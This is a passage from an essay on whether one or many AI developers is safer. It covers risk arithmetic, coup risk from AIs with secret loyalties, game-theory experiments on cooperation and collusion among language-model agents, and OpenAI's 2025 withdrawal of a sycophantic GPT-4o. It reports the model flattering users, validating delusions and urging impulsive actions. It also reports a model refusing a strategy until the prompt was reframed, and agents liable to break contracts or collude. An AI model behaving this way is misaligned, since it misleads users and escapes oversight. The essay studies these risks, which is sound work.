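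Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, openness prevents anyone from gaining too much power as the sole owner of AI. He thought this benefit too small to justify the risk of extinction if progress turned out to be fast and control difficult. In his parable, a group of well-meaning people in the 1920s fears that one country will monopolise uranium, so they invent an atomic bomb that anyone can make from car parts and post the instructions to every household. This prevents the monopoly, but a badly made bomb destroys a hemisphere and nobody survives.

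*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* replies directly to Alexander, arguing that early human-level AI will need computing resources that only a few institutions have. It will also have to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which makes it slow to improve and difficult to hide. Governments could therefore find Dr. Amoral's secret project and stop it. This is reassuring about training a system from scratch, but running a model that somebody else has already trained takes far less computing power. The argument also relies on governments, rather than a crowd of friendly AIs, to contain such a project.

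OpenAI's position moved towards Alexander's. In a passage published by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever conceded that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He expected the company to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing the science was the right short-term strategy, partly because it helped with recruitment.

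OpenAI's leading models are now closed, but the many AIs its founders wanted exist anyway, because several companies compete at the frontier and others publish their models' weights. The measured lag of about three months between the leading models and those anyone can download gives a careful developer some protection from Dr. Amoral, who can get only an older system. AI has not jumped from the level of an animal to far beyond humans in a month, which was Alexander's example of a hard takeoff. Altman's claim that many AIs would contain a dangerous one remains untested, because no AI has yet been powerful enough to need other AIs to contain it.

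### Five developers or one

Altman and Alexander disagree mostly about what happens after one AI fails. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure, and that the failures are independent of one another. If any one failure is fatal, people survive only if all five developers succeed, so the risk is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

If the others can contain a failure, and only all five failing together is fatal, the risk is

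0.1⁵ = 0.001%.

If a single project has a 10% chance of failure and nobody can contain it, the risk is 10%. With five developers, each with the same independent chance of failure, the risk is about four times as high if one failure is enough to cause disaster, but one ten-thousandth as high if all five must fail.

Real cases will lie somewhere in between. If the network can survive one failure but not two, the risk is 8.1%, slightly lower than with a single project. If the network instead contains each failure with some fixed probability, that probability must be about 79% for the network to be as safe as a single project.

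The failures may also share a cause, since developers hire from the same pool of researchers and train on much of the same text. The table uses a simple model of this, in which all five developers succeed or fail together in the stated share of cases, with a 10% chance of failure, and independently in the rest.

| What is fatal | No shared cause | Shared in 10% of cases | Shared in 50% of cases | Always shared |
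|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 41% | 38% | 25% | 10% |
| Two or more failures | 8.1% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10% |
| All five failures | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Single project fails | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared causes of failure weaken the optimistic case most. If the developers succeed or fail together in only one case out of ten, the risk that all five fail rises a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%. That is still a tenth of the single project's risk, but the 0.001% figure depends on a degree of independence that the AI industry almost certainly lacks.

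The calculation also assigns the single project the same 10% risk as each competitor, which its supporters would dispute. If taking more time cut its risk to 2%, five hurried developers at 10% each would have to contain 96% of their failures to match it. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether a single project would use its freedom from competition to be careful.

### Whether attack beats defence

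The commenter who compared AGI development to drawing from an urn believed that, with equal resources, people trying to destroy humanity would beat people trying to protect it, because humans die easily, cannot come back to life and give in to threats against their families. Engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker. If so, a safe AI that arrives three months before a dangerous one might be of little use.

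The commenter called these reasons intuitions, and some are weaker than others. One was that assassins have killed 8% of American presidents in office. But a successor took over each time and the government carried on, so the example also shows that an institution can survive the killing of one of its members. Pathogens are a better example, because one group can release a pathogen in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people.

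One of the post's authors replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could find and share a way to align AI, demonstrate that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems, or show that careful development can be commercially viable. The commenter thought the first, if it happened, would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but gave the other two only 30% and 20%. Companies would also have to give valuable secrets to their competitors, and the commenter had seen little sign of them doing so.

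The author preferred having five AI projects, two of which solve alignment, to having one with a 40% chance of solving it. Adding projects raises the chance that at least one succeeds, just as it raises the chance that at least one fails. If five projects each have an independent 40% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. One project's success helps everyone only if the solution spreads or if that project can protect people from the others. The author expected good projects to outweigh bad ones at current levels of AI ability and for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AIs could design weapons capable of ending the world.

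Computer security is the most practical place to look for evidence, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can write a fix that works for everyone, but attackers can still break into any machine whose owner has not installed it. More capable AI speeds up the search for both sides, so the outcome depends partly on who gets the new model first and how quickly fixes reach users. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that the company took the danger to attackers' targets seriously, but they do not show which side would have gained more from the model.

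Defenders have done best where engineers designed security in from the start. The core of the seL4 operating system comes with mathematical proofs that its components stay isolated from one another, and it protected autonomous vehicles from professional hackers in a test run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Most software has no such proofs. AI that is good at mathematics could make them easier to produce, but old programs will remain in use for years. A network that began with today's software would probably start closer to the any-failure case than Altman suggests.

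The same arithmetic applies to the theft of an AI's weights. In one commenter's example, a spy has a 50% chance of stealing them from a single project. If there are three projects, the spy has to divide the effort and has a 33% chance at each, but the chance of at least one successful theft is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The numbers are invented, and a single project might be a more tempting target or employ more people who could leak. One participant expected the American government to be able to give two to five projects protection near the top of the usual five-level security scale. If so, even the least secure project could still be fairly secure.

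### Who would control the project

A single project could fail by accident, but somebody could also misuse it on purpose. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the analysis behind the LessWrong discussion, treats deliberate misuse as the main objection. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their best guess was that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they stressed how uncertain they were.

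Hadshar and Davidson feared that a single project would make it easier for a small group to stage a coup and, at worst, take permanent control. The project's leaders could keep the best systems to themselves, since no competitor would force them to sell access. They could also give the AIs secret loyalties, meaning hidden tendencies to serve a small group, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect them. The project would also work so closely with the American government that the two would no longer check each other.

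Rules could reduce these risks. The project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby or to invest in media companies. But competing companies must sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share access only because a policy required it. A project with enough power could ignore the policy, and Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan robust enough to prevent that.

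Alexander was much less worried. In the same Slate Star Codex essay, he wrote that he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but that a takeover by a company would be far less bad than human extinction. Much of his disagreement with Forethought is about probabilities. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many in the field do, and thought that a permanent dictatorship could destroy much of the future's value. Someone who thinks misalignment is 50% likely will accept a larger risk of dictatorship to reduce that chance.

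Adding this danger to the calculation makes the single project considerably riskier. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure and, if that doesn't happen, a 10% chance that somebody uses it to seize power. The total risk is 19%. Five developers would then have to contain only about 59% of their failures to match it, instead of 79%. This assumes that nobody could seize power through one of the five, which favors the network, because any of them might gain a decisive lead.

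A merger might not end the race either. Hadshar and Davidson thought that merging the American projects would pool their computing power and lengthen their lead, which could allow a pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. American politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause. With several companies, the government could regulate the domestic race, and firms might compete partly on safety.

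An attempt to build one dominant AI could be dangerous even if it never succeeded. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter on cooperation with AIs, points out that several countries have nuclear weapons. A government that believed a rival's AI would soon take over the world would have reason to attack first, even if such an AI was impossible to build. This is a serious problem for any national project, and an open one might provoke an attack before it had a system to defend itself.

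### Building it together

An international project might avoid some of this. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*, published in January 2026, explores how governments could develop AGI together. In one note, Forethought includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. It describes the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to take it much further.

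One model is Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system. Following it would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment, according to Forethought's interview with Hadshar. The United States would lead a coalition, and the membership and voting rules would have to appeal to the other members. Dividing control among governments makes it harder for one leader to seize the project, provided that the other members have the power to act on their objections.

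A coalition without China would leave the most difficult race in place. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought the argument for merging American and Chinese projects was stronger than that for merging American ones, because Washington can regulate its own companies but nobody can regulate both countries. Another doubted that the two governments would ever agree. A third expected spies to pass everything learned in the joint project to secret national projects. In that case the world would have one official project and several hidden competitors, with less outside scrutiny than the companies have now.

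### When a network becomes a singleton

The alternative is to keep several projects and regulate them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that projects could need a central body's approval to train any significantly more capable model. The government could also require the leading project to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, to stop it from getting too far ahead. Rules like these would support containment and help keep progress even across projects.

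The commenter who brought up the urn objected that such extensive regulation is itself centralisation, since one body decides who may train which models. A co-author of the post replied that "centralisation" should mean a single project doing the initial training. These are different kinds of power, because a single project would hold both the veto and the technology, while a regulator could only stop systems from being built. To seize power with an AI system, the regulator's officials would need help from a company that had one, and the other companies could resist.

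A policed network counts as a singleton in Bostrom's sense if no one can overrule the police. A licensing body in Washington is not a singleton, since Congress can abolish it and other countries can ignore it. A worldwide body that could stop any AI project and defeat any state that resisted would be a singleton, even if thousands of companies sold AI services under it. Bostrom imagined that a singleton might do little except guarantee security, and that people living under it might hardly notice it.

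A central enforcement body would protect the network from individual failures, but nobody could contain a failure of the body itself. If there is a 5% chance that the enforcers turn against everyone else, the overall risk is at least 5%, however well the developers check one another. A network with perfect enforcement therefore has some of the weaknesses of a single project.

Dividing the enforcers' power could reduce that risk. The Foresight Institute recommends the American constitution as a precedent because its framers gave officials limited powers and set institutions against one another, accepting slower government to avoid tyranny. The comparison is imperfect because a worldwide authority would have no neighbours to correct it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might preserve different societies within itself as a safeguard, but they would survive only as long as its rulers chose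 to keep them.

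## Experiments on cooperation among language-model agents

A network needs less policing from above if its members have reasons of their own to cooperate. Researchers test whether AI systems have such reasons by having language models play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, then copying the models or strategies that score best. This selection leaves almost all the agents cooperating in some experiments and almost all acting selfishly in others. Much of the difference seems to come from the rules of the game.

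### How repetition changes the dilemma

Defecting is always the better move in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If there is an 80% chance after each round that the same two players meet again, a match lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds on average, and each player can respond to the other's earlier moves.

A constant defector never cooperates. A reciprocator cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, a strategy called tit for tat. With the payoffs from the earlier table, two reciprocators get 2 points each per round, or 10 each in an average match of five rounds. When a reciprocator meets a constant defector, the reciprocator gets nothing in the first round and the defector gets 3 points. Both then get 1 point in each of the other four rounds, so the reciprocator finishes with 4 points and the defector with 7.

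| Average score per match | Against a reciprocator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 10 | 4 |
| Constant defector | 7 | 5 |

The better strategy now depends on who else is playing. If a fraction *x* of the population are reciprocators and players meet at random, a reciprocator averages 10*x* + 4(1 − *x*) = 4 + 6*x*, and a defector averages 7*x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 + 2*x*. Reciprocators do better when

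4 + 6*x* > 5 + 2*x*, which simplifies to *x* > 1/4.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of another round, the threshold is (1 − *p*)/*p*. It falls to 11% when *p* is 90% and rises to 67% when *p* is 60%. When *p* is 50% or below, reciprocators never do better. Below the threshold, a minority of reciprocators dies out, even though everybody would score more in a population full of them. This supports one detail of the friendly AI society, that humans supply well-behaved founding members.

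Cooperating unconditionally is riskier than reciprocating. A player who always cooperates does as well as a reciprocator while everyone around them cooperates, so such players can become common. But a constant defector earns 15 points against each of them. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than three-eighths of a population that otherwise reciprocates, a new defector earns more than anyone else.

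Cooperation is also easier to sustain when the players don't know which round is the last. In a known final round, defection can't be punished later, so both players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and found that the models defected more often near the end.

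### How selection changes a population

Replicator dynamics is a standard model of how successful strategies spread. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker. A strategy's share of the population grows if the strategy earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. One version multiplies each share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

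Selection increases the share of whichever strategy scores higher on average, whether or not it is cooperative. If 30% of the population are reciprocators, they average 5.8 points and defectors average 5.6. The reciprocators' share rises to 30.4% after one step. Their advantage grows as they meet one another more often, and they reach 99% after about 40 steps. If only 20% are reciprocators, they average 5.2 points against the defectors' 5.4, so their share falls to 19.7% and keeps falling.

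The model only changes the mix of existing strategies, so no new strategy can emerge to exploit the winners.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which they ran with and without reasoning and counted as two models. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points, and they left out the names of the games to make it harder for models to recall a textbook answer.

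One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as above. In the public goods game, three players each keep one unit or put it into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally. A contributor gets only half a unit back from their own contribution. Everyone ends up with 1.5 units if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does, but each player gains by keeping their own unit while the others contribute.

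In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put another $4 into a business that quadruples the money, and the owner decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Each gets $10 if they cooperate, but the owner could keep all $20 by refusing to share. An investor who expects this holds the money back, and each player ends up with $4.

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns that price minus $2. Each seller has a reason to undercut the other slightly, until both charge $2.

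Tewolde and colleagues first ran these games as single rounds and then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition gives the players an 80% chance of another round with the same partners, and they can see the last three rounds.
- Reputation changes the partners every round but shows each player the new partner's record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance.
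- Contracts let players agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and only 1 by defecting. Delegating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does.

A simple contract could require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay them 2 points. The defector's payoff would fall from 3 to 1 and the cooperator's would rise from 0 to 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point would work. The agents had to write the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then vote on which proposal to use.

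Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. For repetition and for reputation with the fuller record, this holds if the chance of further rounds is high enough. Universal defection remains stable too, so the proof doesn't show which outcome real models will reach. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, which increased the share of the higher-scoring models.

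| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not run |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not run |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts clearly did better than reputation, but the order of repetition and mediation is uncertain because their margins of error overlap. Selection pressure removed the little cooperation there was in the single-round games but made cooperation almost universal under the other three mechanisms. This is consistent with the arithmetic of reciprocity, since agents that copy the winners will copy cooperators once the rules make cooperation profitable.

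Without a mechanism such as mediation or contracts, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Yet GPT-4o scored lowest with mediation and with contracts, partly because it often failed to delegate to a mediator when that was the better choice. When the newer models cooperated, their written reasoning mostly appealed to their own payoff and to strategic stability. Greater ability seems to make these agents follow incentives more closely, which helps a network with good rules and harms one without them.

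Payoffs can also be unequal when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. The gap narrowed after selection, as occasional defectors such as GPT-4o became rarer.

The selection results cover only these six models. An agent designed to exploit the winners might have spread among them. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

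### Reputation among strangers

A large network without an enforcer would probably rely most on reputation, since many of its members would never have met. But reputation was the least effective mechanism. In the reputation games, uncertainty about the other players came up in 58% of the models' explanations. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis free-rode or undercut the other players in 50–100% of first rounds.

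The models then punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, so an agent had little reason to build a good reputation. The fuller version, which gave the models more information about past behaviour, made the average result worse.

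An older experiment was more encouraging, at least for one model. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a donor game with 12 agents, who each started with 10 units. In every round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit only if its generosity led others to be generous in turn. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and part of the chain of donations before that.

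After 12 rounds, the richest half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations. In five runs with each model, average wealth rose reliably only among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell in every run with GPT-4o. Some groups based on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

Even Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50–54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Such a minimum would resemble the one-quarter threshold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but five runs are too few to establish that it exists.

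In another version of the experiment, donors could pay to reduce a recipient's wealth by twice the amount they spent. Groups of Claude agents used this punishment in fewer than one encounter in a thousand and became richer on average. Groups of Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Selection may not explain all of Claude's improvement. Each new agent rewrote the advice it received, and Claude might have made the advice slightly more generous each time, regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by including a comparison population from which agents were removed at random. CoopEval avoids it by using replicator dynamics, which copies each model's behaviour unchanged.

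### Cooperative and aggressive strategies

Some researchers ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance instead of choosing one move at a time. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into computer programs. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scientist who could hide findings from a colleague, but complied once the researchers moved the scenario to commercial engineering.

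The programs then competed in a Moran process, a model of selection in small populations that dates from 1958. It works as follows:

1. Every player plays a match of 1,000 rounds against every other player.
2. The simulation picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total score.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random.
4. The process repeats until all the players have the same attitude.

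Luck matters more in a small population than in replicator dynamics, because a good strategy can die out by accident. If all strategies scored equally, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so one that began with 8 of 12 players would take over 67% of the time.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote strategies in response to three styles of prompt, and each of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style was run 500 times from every starting population. In half the conditions, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, to represent mistakes.

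| Starting population | Mistakes | Runs that ended all aggressive | Expected by luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | none | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | none | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

In balanced populations without mistakes, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Neutral strategies, which also mostly cooperated, narrowly came first in the other two. In the bottom row, aggressive strategies won more often than the 67% expected by chance in only three of the 12 combinations, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other nine, they won mainly because they started with a majority.

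Long matches help explain why cooperation did so well. In each round of these experiments, a player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Over 1,000 rounds, two reciprocators earn 3,000 points each, while a constant defector earns 1,004 against a reciprocator. If two reciprocators and ten constant defectors all played one another, each reciprocator would score 12,990 in total and each defector 11,008.

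Mistakes reduce this advantage because reciprocators retaliate against accidental defections, and two reciprocators can then go on punishing each other for many rounds. With a 10% error rate, they average 2.25 points per round over a long match instead of 3. A constant defector facing a reciprocator averages 1.6 instead of about 1, because the reciprocator sometimes cooperates by accident or in reply to the defector's accidental cooperation. More forgiving strategies would recover faster from errors but would also be easier for defectors to exploit.

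Better strategy-writing sometimes helped aggressive strategies more than cooperative ones. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its first drafts, its aggressive strategies earned 91% as much as its cooperative ones, up from 61%. When aggressive strategies started in the majority and no mistakes occurred, their success rate rose from 12% to 59%. All these figures come from one set of strategies per model and prompt, so a new set might produce somewhat different results.

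### Larger groups

The results were much worse when the players interacted in groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of six models and told it to be either "collective" or "exploitative". The models again wrote their strategies in advance, and the agents played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, the 64 highest-scoring users kept their choices. The rest copied other users, with a probability proportional to how well those users had done, and had a 10% chance of a random change. The simulation ended when 75% of users had the same choice, or after 200 generations.

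In the public goods game, contributions were doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group paid for it. In the third game, players shared a common resource, such as a fishery. If everyone held back, the stock recovered fully after each round, but a single round in which everyone took as much as possible destroyed it permanently.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the final populations achieved.

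| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 20% | 12% |
| Collective risk | 52% | 20% |
| Common resource | 73% | 5% |

Exploitative instructions won in every setting except the common resource game with groups of four, where collective instructions won all 100 simulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 with exploitative instructions was the most frequent winner overall. Its strategies defected consistently and exploited more cooperative players. Users who copied successful neighbours therefore ended up with a model that did well against others but badly against copies of itself.

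In the public goods game, larger groups directly weaken the incentive to contribute. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Collective agents are also less likely to be grouped only with each other when groups are larger. If half the population is collective, one in eight collective agents will be in a group of four with three others like it, but practically none will be in a group of 64 with 63 others like it.

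The abstract also reports that newer models tend to produce worse collective outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first, but the detailed results are mixed. In the common resource game, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible outcome unless most users asked for collective behaviour, while the older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better. But Mistral's strategies barely changed with its instructions, so it may have done better only because it was bad at exploitation. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, achieved good results in the public goods game even when every user asked for exploitation.

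### Why the results differ

Zúñiga Bolívar noticed the tension between the two sets of results and left open whether the selection method or the population size explained it. Willis and colleagues used the same selection method for groups of 4 and 64, and the larger groups did worse in all three games, so group size must account for part of the difference. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of agents affects the outcome of a simpler coordination game. Their university, City St George's, said in its summary that researchers have to test a range of group sizes because behaviour can change qualitatively between them.

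Group size is probably not the whole explanation, since exploitative instructions won two of the three games even in groups of four. In a two-person game, a player can punish a defector by refusing to cooperate next time, without hurting anyone else. In a public goods game, a player who stops contributing in protest also hurts the other contributors. The defector may lose little, and the remaining cooperators may stop contributing too.

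The length of the game matters too. The pairs in the Moran experiments played 1,000 rounds, whereas the groups played 20 and knew when the game would end. The lower stakes and the known ending both make defection more tempting.

The studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Cooperation spreads when players can reward or punish particular individuals and expect to deal with them long enough for those consequences to matter. It collapses when they can't, as it did in CoopEval's games without a mechanism. In a group, contracts can restore individual consequences by penalizing whoever defects. In CoopEval's three-player public goods game, 94% of the contracts the models proposed would have made contributing at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did.

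This explanation would be more convincing if researchers tested the same models, with the same selection method, in both kinds of game. If it is right, the models from the Moran experiments should turn exploitative in groups of 64 and cooperate again when enforceable contracts are available. If they stayed exploitative even with contracts, there would have to be another cause, such as difficulty agreeing on terms with so many others.

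### From games to a network

The players in these games had a fixed set of moves and knew what each outcome was worth. Real agents will often be unsure whether another agent cheated them or made a mistake, and the Moran experiments suggest that even a modest error rate weakens cooperation. Real markets also reward many things at once. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market in which agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions. They replaced agents that went bankrupt with altered copies of successful ones. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged for the length of the agents' output instead, accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less.

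Carelessness became more common in that market through selection for cheapness alone. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none of them chose to become careless. Cooperation could disappear in the same way if cooperative agents also tended to have a trait that buyers disliked, such as slowness, though what buyers of AI actually reward is a separate question.

Selection must also be able to remove the worst players. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) describes a five-round prisoner's dilemma in which some agents persistently favoured defection. The cooperation rate fell from 95% to 83% with GPT-5.5, and from 78% to 65% with GLM-4.7. These rates include the extremists' own moves, so the other agents changed their behaviour less than the figures imply. In a real network, a government or criminal group might keep paying for such agents however badly they scored.

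Agents told to maximise their own points can cooperate without anyone having solved the problem of giving AIs good values, which is much of the attraction of a network. But an agent that keeps its contracts only to avoid losing points has no reason to keep them once it is strong enough to ignore the penalty. Such cooperation therefore still requires AIs to progress at similar rates. These games don't test what happens otherwise, since none of them let a player grow powerful enough to leave.

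Mediation and contracts also depended on the software that ran the experiment to enforce them. It carried out every mediator's plan and collected every payment, and nobody could bribe or defy it. Outside the laboratory, courts or trading platforms would have to do this, as in Google DeepMind's proposal for regulated markets of AI agents. A limited enforcer could support ordinary contracts between agents, but it would need to be much stronger to hold the most powerful AI to a contract it wanted to break.

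Finally, none of the players were human, so these experiments cannot show whether AIs would cooperate with people who respond more slowly and have less to offer them than other AIs do. Language models may also be a poor guide to how people would behave in the same games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small open models with data from human players, and every model's cooperation rate differed from the human one.

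The welfare scores don't count anyone outside the game, so price-fixing raises them. In the traveler's dilemma, a perfect score of 1 means that both sellers charge $5 and never undercut each other. Tewolde and colleagues, like Vallinder and Hughes before them, warn that methods for promoting cooperation could also promote collusion. Any plan for AIs to check one another's work has to prevent such collusion.

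## The GPT-4o flattery episode and what users select for

The LessWrong commenter who proposed a safe network expected engineers and users to keep whatever kinds of friendliness worked. The repeated-game experiments don't test this, because their agents succeed by scoring points against one another and no customer judges them. OpenAI accidentally ran a closer test in April 2025, when it trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' ratings. People who tried the new version liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

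### What OpenAI changed

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI explained the episode twice, first in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on May 2, in the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't. Under the definition in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who judge its answers to make those answers look better without improving them.

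OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of ideal answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

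The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, the honest answer scores 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w* = 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one scores 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 6 + 3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is more than one-third. At a weight of 30%, the honest answer leads by 7.1 to 6.9, but at 40% it trails by 6.8 to 7.2. A modest change in the weights can reverse which answers training reinforces,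 even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

### The release and the withdrawal

The standard tests before the launch generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the model because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as wrong.

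OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised there was a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

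The first half of this episode counts against the commenter's claim. A thumbs-up records how somebody feels about one answer just after reading it. If ChatGPT encourages a person to quit a job on impulse, they may approve of the answer immediately and regret quitting months later, and the rating won't reflect that regret. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The resulting model gave answers that the company called "overly supportive but disingenuous".

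The recovery went better. OpenAI began the full withdrawal only four days after it began the release, and people outside the company helped expose what its tests had missed. Bostrom hoped for this kind of recovery in a world with several centres of power. But this case was easy because the flattery was blatant, and OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A developer that had published the model's weights could not have recalled the copies.

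OpenAI promised to test future models for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its promise to let users choose from several default personalities could work against these changes, because some users might choose a flattering one.

### Whether people prefer flattery

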